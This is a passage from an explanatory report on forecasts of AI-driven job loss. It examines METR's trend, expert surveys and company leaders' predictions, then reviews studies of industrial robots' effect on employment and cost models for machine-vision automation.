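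The effect on a forecast depends on whether the gap is growing. If real work always lagged by a factor of 33, the delay would be about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace, and a forecaster could accept Naam's numbers and move the date later. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, forecasters can't use the test trend to date real work, even with a delay. Four months of data from one company is not enough to settle whether the gap is growing.

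### The drop-in worker

Even a reliable model has to fit into a workplace. Many forecasters think this will become easy, because future AI systems will join a company much as a remote employee does. The best-known version is the "drop-in remote worker" that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Such a system would use the company's ordinary software, exchange messages with colleagues and work on a project for weeks, and the employer would not need to build anything around it.

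The idea is plausible for office work because companies already give new remote staff an account, documents to read and a manager to ask, and a system that can operate a computer could use all of these. It would need no gripper, fixture or safety fence. METR's trend makes the idea more plausible. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor who doesn't know the project could do in two hours. A forecaster who extends the trend can therefore imagine a contractor who completes a day's assignment, then a month's.

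An employee who stays for years learns things a new hire doesn't know, such as which customer always pays late and why the last reorganization failed. To replace that employee, an AI would have to learn such things on the job, and the ability to complete longer self-contained tasks does not show that it can.

Aschenbrenner also concluded that adoption could stay low for years and then suddenly jump. Today's models take a lot of work to integrate, and companies may still be doing that work when drop-in workers arrive and make it unnecessary. This is the strongest form of the extrapolation explanation. Slow adoption today would not be evidence against it, so a better test is whether newer agents need less setup than older ones did, which a later section examines.

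### Asking AI researchers for dates

Another approach is to ask the people who build AI. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and the 50 percent date was 2116.

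The 69-year gap is hard to justify. If machines can do every task, they can do the tasks that make up every occupation. Both questions excluded work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and both were about what is feasible rather than what firms adopt, so slow adoption cannot explain the difference. Respondents who read the word "occupation" may have thought of the parts of a job that no task list includes, or pictured the hardest job they could think of, but the survey cannot show which.

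The dates are also unstable. A similar survey a year earlier put them at 2060 and 2164, so the first moved by 13 years and the second by 48. People can quote the same survey to sound alarming, by choosing 2047, or reassuring, by choosing 2116. AI researchers probably expect machines to become capable of nearly all work eventually, but have no settled view of when. Knowing how to train models also gives them no special insight into how employers will use those models.

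### Dario Amodei's forecast

Company leaders make the most widely quoted forecasts. In May 2025, Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Unlike METR's trend, these forecasts cover the last two links in the chain, but they leave out the links in between.

The forecast makes two claims, one about job losses and one about unemployment, and neither implies the other. If half of the US labor force does office work and a quarter of those workers have entry-level jobs, losing half of those entry-level jobs would put 6.25 percent of the labor force out of work. That would raise unemployment from 4.2 percent, its rate in June 2026, to about 10.5 percent if none of the displaced workers found other work or stopped looking. Unemployment would reach 20 percent only if the losses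 spread far beyond entry-level office jobs.

Amodei has since changed his emphasis more than once, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he argued, more hopefully, that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent expands to fill the worker's time and productivity rises about tenfold. In June he returned to the warning and suggested that lasting job loss might be an intrinsic property of the technology.

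The hopeful argument depends on demand. If each worker produces ten times as much, a firm needs all its workers only if it sells ten times as much. If its sales triple, it needs three in ten. Amodei's view of what AI can do has changed much less than his view of how employers and customers will respond.

Amodei's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later. That does not contradict Amodei, whose five-year forecast runs until May 2030. McCrory's reason is that AI's abilities remain uneven. Every occupation in the Labor Department's database includes tasks that Anthropic's model Claude does not handle. This is a good reason to doubt that whole occupations will soon disappear, but machines can displace workers long before they can do every task, as the self-checkout kiosks did when they replaced three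 cashiers without doing the age checks.

In September Anthropic outlined how the US job market might change under three levels of disruption. The possible changes include the loss of one in five white-collar jobs in four years, according to *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026). The 2025 forecast of a loss of half applied only to entry-level white-collar jobs. If a quarter of white-collar jobs are entry-level, that forecast meant a loss of one white-collar job in eight, which is smaller than one in five.

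### The Karger survey

The most careful attempt to separate AI progress from its economic effects is the survey by Karger and colleagues, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The sample included 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy professionals, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey. The expert samples are small and self-selected, since only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts contacted completed it.

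Respondents first estimated how likely each of three scenarios was to best match AI in 2030. The table lists some of the abilities that define each scenario and the average probability economists gave it.

| Scenario | Software and office work | Physical work | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day | Robots unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
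| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days | Robots wash dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis drive anywhere people can | 47.4% |
| Rapid | AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, paralegals, clerical workers and customer service agents | Robots can assist in any home or factory | 14.0% |

Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 12.6 percent chance, and the public gave it 18.1 percent. The week-long horizon that METR has since measured doesn't show that software is already close to the moderate scenario. It refers to success half the time on test tasks, whereas the scenario requires AI to complete almost all freelance jobs of that length, at human cost and reliability.

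Respondents then forecast the US economy overall and under each of the three scenarios. Labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025, when the economy was growing at about 2.4 percent a year. Each cell shows the group's median forecast overall, then under the rapid scenario.

| Group | Annual growth, 2025–2029 | Annual growth, 2045–2049 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
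|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 61.0% / 59.1% | 58.3% / 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 61.1% / 60.0% | 60.0% / 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 62.0% / 59.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 62.0% / 60.6% | 60.0% / 57.7% |

The AI experts, a group combining the industry and policy professionals, expected faster growth than the economists did if progress is rapid, but they did not expect more people to leave the labor force by 2030. The economists put unemployment in 2030 at 5 percent overall and 6 percent in the rapid scenario, far below Amodei's range.

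Economists expected large losses in the long run. They thought labor force participation would fall to 59.2 percent by 2050 even with slow AI progress, mainly because the population is aging. In the rapid scenario, they expected it to be a further 4.2 percentage points lower. That is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs.

In the rapid scenario, the economists expected skilled trades and industrial jobs to shrink from about 13 percent of the labor force to 8 percent by 2050, while business and analytical jobs stayed near 20 percent. Amodei and many practitioners instead expect office work to be displaced first. The forecasts may differ partly because the scenario assumes capable robots, which is the assumption practitioners doubt most.

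To explain why great advances in AI would change growth so little, economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption, pointing to electricity, cars and personal computers. This is close to the friction explanation. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may also have encouraged caution by displaying historical data prominently next to the questions.

### What the experts disagree about

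Two economists may forecast different participation rates because they expect different AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Karger and colleagues separated the two by splitting up the variance, a measure of how widely the forecasts spread. For participation in 2050, 57 percent of the variance came from each economist's own uncertainty about what would happen within a given AI scenario, and 40 percent came from disagreement among economists about those outcomes. Disagreement about how likely the scenarios were contributed only 0.2 percent.

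Karger and colleagues conclude from this comparison that experts disagree mainly about economic effects. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, that people who disagree about the economy mostly disagree about how capable AI will become.

The 0.2 percent probably understates disagreement about AI progress, because Karger and colleagues combined the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario less than a 17 percent chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60 percent. Once the scenarios are combined, an economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress appear to agree about AI, and any resulting difference in their forecasts counts as a disagreement about economics. Respondents may also have interpreted the same scenario differently. Those who departed from the descriptions usually assumed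 faster progress in office work and slower progress in robotics.

The result also depends on how mild the economists thought the rapid scenario would be. A quarter of them put its probability at 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 20 percent or more. Their median forecasts for participation in 2030 were 61.5 percent in the slow scenario and 59.1 percent in the rapid one, only 2.4 points apart. Raising the probability of the rapid scenario from 6.7 to 20 percent therefore changes the overall forecast by 0.3 points. The same increase would change the forecast much more for someone who thinks rapid progress would put half the workforce out of work.

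### How a calm forecast can contain a severe scenario

The rapid scenario is more severe than the small gap between the overall and rapid forecasts can suggest. In that scenario, economists expected participation to fall by 3.5 points by 2030, from 62.6 to 59.1 percent, or about 9.5 million of the roughly 270 million American adults. But they gave the scenario only a 14 percent chance, so it lowers the overall forecast by 0.14 × 3.5, or 0.49 points, about 1.3 million people. Even that overstates the effect of AI, because participation would fall by about 1.1 points with slow progress too.

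A median can leave out even more. Suppose a forecaster sees an 86 percent chance that participation will be 61.5 percent and a 14 percent chance that it will fall to 45 percent. The probability-weighted average is 59.2 percent, but the median is 61.5. The median would stay the same even if the forecaster lowered the 45 to 30.

The economists' forecasts contain a tail of this kind. Combined across respondents, they imply about a 14 percent chance that participation will be below 45 percent in 2050 if progress is rapid. Multiplied by the 14 percent chance of rapid progress, this gives an overall chance of about 2 percent. Participation that low would mean well over 40 million fewer adults in the labor force than at today's rate. Karger and colleagues also report the economists' median for 2050, a participation rate of 58 percent, but a reader would not guess from that number alone that the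 forecasts include a possible collapse.

### Questions to put to any forecast

Readers can ask which link in the chain a job-loss forecast predicts, by when, for which work, and under what condition. Here are the answers for four of the forecasts above.

| Forecast | Link | By when | Which work | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-long tasks, from METR's trend | The system can do the work in a test | July 2028 | Mostly software tasks with checkable answers | The horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months |
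| Grace and colleagues | The system can do the work, and more cheaply than people | 2047 or 2116, at 50 percent | All tasks or all occupations | Research continues without major disruption |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Firms employ fewer people, and unemployment rises | May 2030 at the latest | Entry-level office work | None stated |
| Karger and colleagues' 10 million lost jobs | Total employment falls | 2050 | The whole US economy | AI progress is rapid by 2030 |

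The condition is often the first part of a forecast that news reports drop. The economists in the survey gave the rapid scenario only a 14 percent chance, so a report that they expect AI to cause the loss of 10 million jobs would misrepresent the survey. A report that they expect little effect on jobs would leave out the losses they expected under that scenario.

The questions work equally well on practitioners' predictions. An integrator who says that AI will never replace the people on a packing line might mean that no robot can handle the bags, that a robot could but would cost too much, or that the plant would move the packers to other work. Better grippers would undermine the first claim and cheaper installation would undermine the second, but neither would be much evidence for or against the third.

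## What industrial robots did to employment

The last two steps of a job-loss forecast, that firms that automate employ fewer people and that total employment falls, are the hardest to check. Factories have used industrial robots long enough for economists to study both. Robots appear to have reduced employment in the United States but not in Germany, and many of the firms that bought them later hired more people.

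### How many robots there are

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counts a machine as an industrial robot if it runs automatically and users can reprogram it for different tasks, such as welding, painting or packing. Looms, cranes and elevators do not qualify. The federation reported in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that factories had a record 5 million robots in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier and over twice as many as seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year, most of them in China.

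| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | just under 25,000 | −8% |

A few industries buy most industrial robots. Makers of electronics, cars, and metal goods and machinery installed 254,000 of China's 354,000 robots, or 72 percent, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

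The federation expects installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. It also says that easier programming and integration are making robots cheaper to deploy, as the extrapolation explanation would predict. But its forecast implies growth of about 7 percent a year after 2026, down from 11 percent in 2025, so the industry does not seem to expect a sudden jump.

### The task model

Economists who study robots often start from a model in which making a product takes many tasks, some of which robots can do. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, derive from it an equation for employment in an industry where robots take over more of the tasks. For small changes it can be written as:

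ΔL/L = −Δθ/(1 − θ) + (1/α) × ΔY/Y − (σ + 1/α − 1) × ΔP/P

L is employment in the industry, θ is the share of its tasks that robots do, Y is the total output of the local economy, and P is the price of the industry's product. α is the weight of the tasks in production, and buildings and other equipment make up the rest. σ measures how readily customers switch to a product that gets cheaper.

The first term is the displacement effect. If robots go from doing 20 percent of tasks to 28 percent, people do 72 of every 100 tasks instead of 80, which cuts the need for labor by 10 percent. The second term is the productivity effect. Cheaper production makes the economy richer, which raises demand for the work people still do. The last term is positive when the automating industry's price falls, because customers then buy more from it.

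Whether employment rises or falls depends on how much money the robots save. The table shows two cases with invented changes in output and price. Both cases use an α of two-thirds and a σ of 1, which are close to the values Acemoglu and Restrepo choose and make both multipliers 1.5.

| Effect on employment in the industry | Small saving | Large saving |
|---|---|---|
| Robots go from 20% to 28% of the tasks | −10% | −10% |
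| Local output rises by 1% or by 2% | +1.5% | +3% |
| The product's price falls by 2% or by 6% | +3% | +9% |
| Total | −5.5% | +2% |

The robots take over the same tasks in both columns. A robot that is barely cheaper than the workers it replaces harms employment most, because it displaces them without making the product much cheaper.

Acemoglu and Restrepo cite an estimate that about two-thirds of the cost of robots goes to local integrators. Practitioners usually point to integration costs as a reason robots spread slowly. In the model, these costs also leave less savings to pass on to customers, so the robots that factories do install create less new demand for labor.

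The savings may have been small. Schneider (2024), in *Do robots boost productivity?*, collected more than 1,800 estimates from 81 studies and found strong signs that researchers tend to publish the favorable ones. After correcting for this, he concluded that robots had raised productivity marginally at best. If so, the history of robots looks more like the left-hand column.

The equation has no separate term for new tasks, such as maintaining the robots or designing products that only robots can assemble. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call the effect of new tasks on labor demand the reinstatement effect. It raises the share of tasks that people do, the reverse of displacement. In their model it always increases the demand for labor, but new tasks may not keep pace with displacement. They estimate that US employment grew more slowly over the previous three decades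 because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while fewer new tasks appeared and productivity grew more slowly.

### How the American study isolates the effect of robots

Comparing employment in places that bought many robots with employment in places that bought few would be misleading, because a recession in Detroit, for example, would change both how many robots local carmakers buy and how many people they employ. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used European data to construct a measure of robot use that did not depend on local conditions.

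1. For each of 19 industries, they calculated how many robots per thousand workers Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden added between 1993 and 2007. They subtracted the robots that growth in the industry's output would explain.
2. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are areas within which most people both live and work, and looked up each zone's mix of industries in 1970, before robots spread.
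3. They multiplied each industry's share of local employment by its European robot figure and added up the results to get the zone's exposure to robots.
4. They used this exposure to predict American robot use in each zone, and then compared changes in employment and wages between 1990 and 2007.

Suppose 10 percent of a zone's workers make cars and 5 percent make electronics. If the car industry added 20 robots per thousand workers, the electronics industry added 10, and other industries added none, the zone's exposure is 0.10 × 20 + 0.05 × 10, or 2.5 robots per thousand workers. This measure is different from a job's exposure.

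The European countries were ahead of the United States in robotics. A recession in Detroit cannot explain why French carmakers bought robots, so a pattern shared by all five countries is more likely due to improvements in robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo also adjusted for the age, education and ethnicity of each zone's population, its reliance on manufacturing, competition from Chinese imports and the decline of routine jobs.

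"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" found that one more robot per thousand workers in a commuting zone lowered the share of its population in work by 0.39 percentage points, and hourly wages by 0.77 percent, relative to other zones. That is about six fewer people in work for each robot. Only about a third of the lost jobs were in manufacturing. Most of the others were in businesses such as construction, shops and personal services, which lost customers as local incomes fell. About three-quarters of the additional people without work left the labor force, so they were not counted as unemployed.

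The United States added about 120,000 robots in this period. If each eliminated about 6.3 jobs, the total would be about 756,000, but that ignores benefits to the rest of the country, where people could buy cheaper goods and earn profits from the robots. Including these benefits, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the country lost 3.3 jobs per robot, or about 400,000 in total, and that wages fell by 0.42 percent. The loss was serious for the people affected but small for the economy as a whole. By comparison, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected rapid AI progress to eliminate about 10 million jobs by 2050.

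### Objections to the method

The national figure is the least certain. Comparing commuting zones shows only how much worse the exposed ones did than the others, so it would miss any rise in employment that cheaper goods brought equally to every zone. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate such nationwide effects using a model and several assumptions, including that robots cut costs by about 30 percent and that each robot does the work of three people in the tasks it takes over. They report that reasonable changes to these numbers make little difference, but they advise more caution about the national estimate than about the local one.

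The local estimate would be wrong if something else hurt the same industries in both Europe and the United States. For example, cheap imports could have led French and American manufacturers to buy robots and also to cut jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo found little connection between an industry's use of robots and its exposure to Chinese imports, and the industries that added the most robots expanded their output, which declining industries would be unlikely to do. The exposed zones had also developed much like the others from 1970 to 1990. These checks make such a shared cause less likely, but they can't rule out an unmeasured shock that began in the 1990s.

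The study's findings might also mainly reflect the car industry, which used 38 percent of all robots. Detroit's exposure exceeded that of West Palm Beach, Florida, by about nine robots per thousand workers. But when Acemoglu and Restrepo left out the 1 percent of zones with the highest exposure, the estimated effect on employment grew.

The size of the estimated effect depends on the method. Without an adjustment for light manufacturing, the employment effect is about 30 percent smaller. Extending the period to 2014 makes it about 40 percent smaller, possibly because wages kept falling in the exposed zones and some of the jobs came back. The data are also incomplete, since the federation did not assign about 30 percent of the robots to any industry and its American figures by industry begin only in 2004. The evidence for some local job loss is good, but "six jobs per robot" is more precise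 than the evidence supports.

### What happened in other countries

Studies of other countries disagree, even when they use the same method. *Will robot replace workers?* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2024) reviews many of them. Chiacchio and colleagues studied regions of the European Union and found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.16 to 0.20 percentage points, about half the local American figure. Dauth and colleagues studied German regions from 1994 to 2014 and found no loss of total employment, because growth in other sectors made up for the lost manufacturing jobs.

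Germany had so many more robots than its neighbors that Acemoglu and Restrepo left it out of their European average. Its experience suggests that the effect of robots on jobs can vary with what else the economy produces and how employers treat their workers.

In *Robots at Work* (2018), Graetz and Michaels compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth, a more favorable result than Schneider's review supports. They found no significant fall in total employment, but robots reduced low-skilled workers' share of it. Reljic and colleagues later found that robots increased overall employment in European manufacturing, mainly among managers and technicians, but did not benefit manual workers.

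Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, find that robots' average effects on employment or pay are close to zero. Guarascio and colleagues combined 644 estimates of the effect on employment from 33 studies. Tier's master's thesis, *A meta-analysis of the effect of robotics upon labour employment*, used 2,438 estimates from 32 studies and found little evidence of a clear relationship. For pay, *Robots and Wages* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2025) combined 2,468 estimates from 55 papers and found an average effect close to zero. There are also signs that researchers writing about the United States preferentially report negative results, which is a reason to be a little more skeptical of the American findings.

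An average near zero is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because of how Guarascio and colleagues put the studies on a common scale. They converted each estimate to a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1:

r = t / √(t² + df)

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and df is roughly the number of observations. The average r was −0.02, and methods that rely on the most precise estimates gave values between −0.004 and 0.007. But r depends heavily on sample size. Acemoglu and Restrepo's local estimate has a t of about −4.3 and 722 observations, so r is about −0.16. With the same t and 900,000 observations, roughly the number in Dauth and colleagues' data on individual workers, r would be about −0.005. A value near zero can therefore result from a large sample and does not show how many jobs were lost per robot.

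The average also combines studies of single firms with studies of whole regions, which measure different effects. The studies are not fully independent either. Guarascio and colleagues warn that researchers often copy the most influential papers, including their statistical methods, so a flaw in one of those papers could be repeated across much of the literature. The meta-analyses are good evidence that robots have not already caused mass unemployment, but they do not show that the losses in exposed American regions weren't real.

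### Why firms that buy robots often grow

Studies of individual firms generally find more favorable effects on employment. Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Robots and Firms*, followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that adopted robots increased their output by 20 to 25 percent within four years, and their employment by about 10 percent. Aghion and colleagues found that French firms with robots added both skilled and unskilled jobs.

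Acemoglu and other co-authors also found slightly positive effects on employment at French firms that adopted robots. Across whole industries, however, Guarascio and colleagues report that a 20 percent increase in robot installations was associated with a fall in employment of about 3.2 percent. This is probably because adopting firms grow partly by taking customers from their competitors, which economists call business stealing.

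In a hypothetical example, two plants each employ 100 people to make 1,000 units of the same product a week. Plant A installs robots and then needs 7 workers for every 100 units instead of 10. It cuts its price, which raises total sales of the product by 5 percent and attracts many of plant B's customers.

| | Units before | Workers before | Units after | Workers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A, with robots | 1,000 | 100 | 1,500 | 105 |
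| Plant B, without robots | 1,000 | 100 | 600 | 60 |
| Both plants | 2,000 | 200 | 2,100 | 165 |

Plant A has hired five people, so a study of adopting firms would record a gain. But the two plants together have lost 35 jobs, all at the plant without robots. If plant A had kept its old share of the market, it would have needed about 74 workers.

Growth can also come before the robots, because firms with full order books have the money to automate and often can't find enough workers. Benmelech and Zator studied German firms, assuming that they bought robots mainly because of labor shortages. The firms that used robots heavily added jobs, but in the industries and regions most exposed to automation, the effect on employment was slightly negative. Comparisons of firms with and without robots may therefore overstate the jobs robots create by including growth that would have happened anyway.

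Studies of Denmark and Finland show that the effect on jobs also depends on how firms use the machines. In *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (first circulated in 2019), Anders Humlum found that Danish firms that adopted robots expanded their output but laid off production workers and hired technical staff. He estimated that robots had raised average real wages slightly while lowering those of production workers in manufacturing. In *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand*, Hirvonen and colleagues (2022) studied Finnish manufacturers that received subsidies for advanced machinery, including robots. These firms took on more workers and did not shift toward more educated ones, mainly because they used the machines to make new products. Subsidized firms may have had different plans from firms that buy robots to save on wages, so the Finnish result probably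 does not apply to every installation.

### What an integrator can and cannot see

An integrator who says that nobody lost a job at any plant where he installed robots may well be right. Firms that buy robots are often growing, and they can move people to other work or wait for them to retire. In Germany, Dauth and colleagues found that manufacturing workers in regions exposed to robots tended to stay with their employers, often in new roles. Most of the adjustment fell on young people entering the labor market, because manufacturers created fewer jobs for them.

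Strictly speaking, someone a factory never hired has not been displaced, because no machine took over their tasks. But employment is still lower, and nobody at the plant would notice. An integrator would also have little reason to visit the competitor that lost its orders, or the restaurant near the competitor's plant that closed a year later.

His testimony is therefore good evidence about the plants he knows but weak evidence about total employment. Conversely, even if robots reduce employment in a region, the typical installation may not lead to layoffs, and forecasters who expect them there will often be wrong.

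### What robots can tell us about general AI

The figure of 3.3 jobs per robot has no useful equivalent for AI. It describes expensive machines that factories had to set up one at a time, mainly for tasks such as welding, assembly and moving materials. The United States added only about one robot per thousand workers in 14 years. A company can give a language model to thousands of employees at once, and this would affect office work as well as factory work. If AI agents need as much engineering at each workplace as robots did, their effects might also arrive slowly. We can't tell from the robot studies whether they will, because the machines in them were narrow systems.

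Economies may not adjust to AI the way they adjusted to robots, either. German workers could find jobs outside manufacturing because robots had not entered most other sectors. If AI takes over tasks in business services and factories at the same time, displaced workers will have fewer jobs to move to. The effect would also be harder to measure by comparing regions, since few regions would be untouched. *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Huang, 2024) makes such a comparison, but it covers 2010 to 2021, before the release of ChatGPT.

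The task model gives another reason not to extrapolate linearly from the robot results. When the machines' share of tasks rises from 20 to 30 percent, people lose an eighth of the work they had. When it rises from 80 to 90 percent, they lose half, although the machines have taken over the same number of tasks. Robots have displaced people mostly at the lower end of this range. Small effects so far are therefore compatible with large ones later, even if the technology improves at a steady pace.

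The model also complicates forecasts of mass job loss. If the extrapolation explanation is right and general-purpose systems need little integration, they would spread faster than robots did and displace more people. But they would also save more money on each task, which strengthens the productivity effect, so cheap, easily installed AI could reduce employment less per task than an expensive robot. The total effect would depend on how many tasks AI takes over, how much more customers buy when prices fall, and whether new tasks appear for people, none of which can be estimated from the robot studies.

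## When machine vision is worth buying

Cameras and software could do many of the visual checks that people do at work, but a firm will buy such a system only if it costs less than the labor it saves. Two studies by researchers at MIT, IBM and elsewhere estimate how often that is true in the United States. The first covers only systems that take over a whole task, while the second allows for partial automation.

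### The bakery calculation

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a small bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. The bakers spend about 6 percent of their time checking that ingredients have not spoiled. A vision system that did all the checking would save the bakery at most $14,400 a year (5 × $48,000 × 0.06).

To find out whether such a saving justifies the purchase, Svanberg and colleagues use a model with three parts:

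1. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker has to be to do it acceptably.
2. They estimated the cost of building, maintaining and running an AI system that accurate.
3. They compared this cost with the pay for the same work at firms of different sizes.

Engineering alone makes the system far too expensive for the bakery. Svanberg and colleagues take their figures from a case study of one project, which cost $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. Over five years, with later costs discounted at 5 percent a year, that comes to about $2.9 million, before the firm pays for images or computing. The bakery's savings over the same period would be worth about $65,000. A firm would need about 220 bakers to break even on the engineering. Svanberg and colleagues call the break-even size the minimum viable scale.

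The bakery would also find it hard to turn the saved time into money. Six percent of an eight-hour shift is about 29 minutes. The five bakers' checks add up to less than a third of one job, so the owner could not dismiss anyone and would gain only if the bakers had other useful work to do. If they check the flour while they measure it, a camera might save no time.

Svanberg and colleagues applied the model to 414 vision tasks in US businesses outside farming. They found that 36 percent of jobs include at least one task that machine vision could do, but only 8 percent include one that would be cheaper for the firm to automate. Measured by pay, 23 percent of the vision work was worth automating. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

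Changing the cost assumptions one at a time never raised the 23 percent share above 33 percent. Assuming that a system was worth twice as much as the worker it replaced raised it only to 30 percent. The share changes so little because vision tasks are spread in small amounts across many firms. The engineering cost estimate is weaker because it comes from a single IBM project on time-series forecasting, which did not involve images. About 40 percent of the tasks need accuracy above 95 percent, and Svanberg and colleagues had no cost data for that range, so they extrapolated. Their study is good evidence of a large gap between exposure and profitable automation, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

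### Choosing how accurate the system should be

The bakery either automates the whole task or leaves it alone. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, let the firm choose how accurate its system should be. Their equation for the cost of a task simplifies to:

C = (1 − δr) × W + κ

W is the cost of having people do the whole task, δ is the share of the task that is visual, r is the share of the visual work that the AI saves, and κ is the cost of building and running the AI. Greater accuracy raises both r and κ, and the firm looks for the accuracy at which the total cost, C, is lowest. Suppose W is $1 million, δ is 0.8 and r is 0.75. The firm would still pay people $400,000, so the system is worth buying if it costs less than $600,000.

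To estimate how quickly κ rises, Li and colleagues took an image-recognition model that had already learned 500 categories and trained it further on new ones. Engineers call this extra training fine-tuning. They varied the number of categories, the number of images, the amount of training and the size of the model, which gave them 4,000 observations. The results fit a formula of this form:

H = K × (A/D^p + B/T^q + E/M^s + G)

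H is the uncertainty that remains after the model has given its answer, D is the number of training images, T is the number of training steps, and M is the size of the model. The other letters are constants for a given number of categories. Increasing D, T or M shrinks only its own term, and each further increase shrinks it by less. With ten categories, for example, q is 0.43, so doubling the training steps cuts the second term by about a quarter. Doubling them again takes twice as many additional steps and removes only about a quarter of what is left.

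The table shows how much of the visual work a smaller and a larger system would save.

| Decision | Smaller system | Larger system |
|---|---|---|
| Between 2 categories | 80.4% | 91.1% |
| Among 500 categories | 35.1% | 75.1% |

Training the larger system takes four times as many images and about 100 times as much computing. With two categories to choose between, this saves only 11 percentage points more of the work, so many firms would settle for the smaller system. With 500 categories, the extra images and computing more than double the share of work saved.

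### Turning accuracy into labor saved

A system that is right 90 percent of the time does not necessarily do 90 percent of the work. Li and colleagues measure the work by its entropy, a quantity from information theory that describes how uncertain someone is before making a decision:

H_task = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability of each category, and the sum runs over all categories. If n categories are equally likely, the entropy is ln n, which is 0.69 for two categories and 5.56 for 260, roughly the number that Li and colleagues assign to a zoologist classifying animals.

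Doing the task means reducing this uncertainty to the level that a competent worker normally leaves, H_req. If the AI reduces it to H_AI, the share of the visual work it saves is:

r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req)

Suppose an AI choosing between two options reduces the uncertainty from 0.69 to 0.25 (H_AI), and a worker's usual accuracy corresponds to an uncertainty of 0.10 (H_req). Then r, the AI's share of the visual work, is 0.44/0.59, or about 0.75, and a person does the remaining quarter. When H_AI falls to H_req, r is 1 and the firm needs nobody for the visual work.

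The formula assumes that working time is proportional to the uncertainty a person has to resolve. Li and colleagues support this with the Hick–Hyman law, a finding from psychology that people take longer to react when they have more options, in proportion to the entropy of the choice. But the experiments behind the law measured quick reactions. An inspector who has to unpack a part and turn it over must do this whether the AI has narrowed the possible defects to two or ten, so the formula may overstate the saving for such work.

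It also assumes that the person carries on exactly where the AI stops. Li and colleagues themselves cite research by Agarwal and colleagues that casts doubt on this. In an experiment, AI predictions did not always improve radiologists' diagnoses. Later work by Agarwal and colleagues suggests letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about and giving people the rest, partly because people make less effort when they see a confident prediction.

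To apply the model, Li and colleagues collected data on 420 tasks in 263 occupations. They recruited 3,778 survey respondents online and describe them as domain experts, though they required only two years of work experience and familiarity with a relevant occupation. The respondents estimated how often workers make mistakes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, estimated how many visual decisions each task involves and how many categories each decision has, and five researchers checked its answers.

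The number of decisions matters because errors add up. A truck driver's vehicle inspection, for example, has about 20 yes-or-no checks. If drivers get 2 percent of inspections wrong, a system must get no more than about 0.1 percent of the individual checks wrong to match them.

### Why partial automation can cost least

Suppose a firm would spend $2 million on the visual part of a task over five years. The table's prices for AI systems are invented. They rise steeply near the end, as the fine-tuning results suggest, and leave out the small cost of running the systems. The last column shows what ten such firms would spend in total if they shared one system.

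| Visual work done by AI | Price of the system | Total cost, one firm | Total cost, ten firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $2,000,000 | $20,000,000 |
| 60% | $700,000 | $1,500,000 | $8,700,000 |
| 80% | $800,000 | $1,200,000 | $4,800,000 |
| 90% | $950,000 | $1,150,000 | $2,950,000 |
| 100% | $1,600,000 | $1,600,000 | $1,600,000 |

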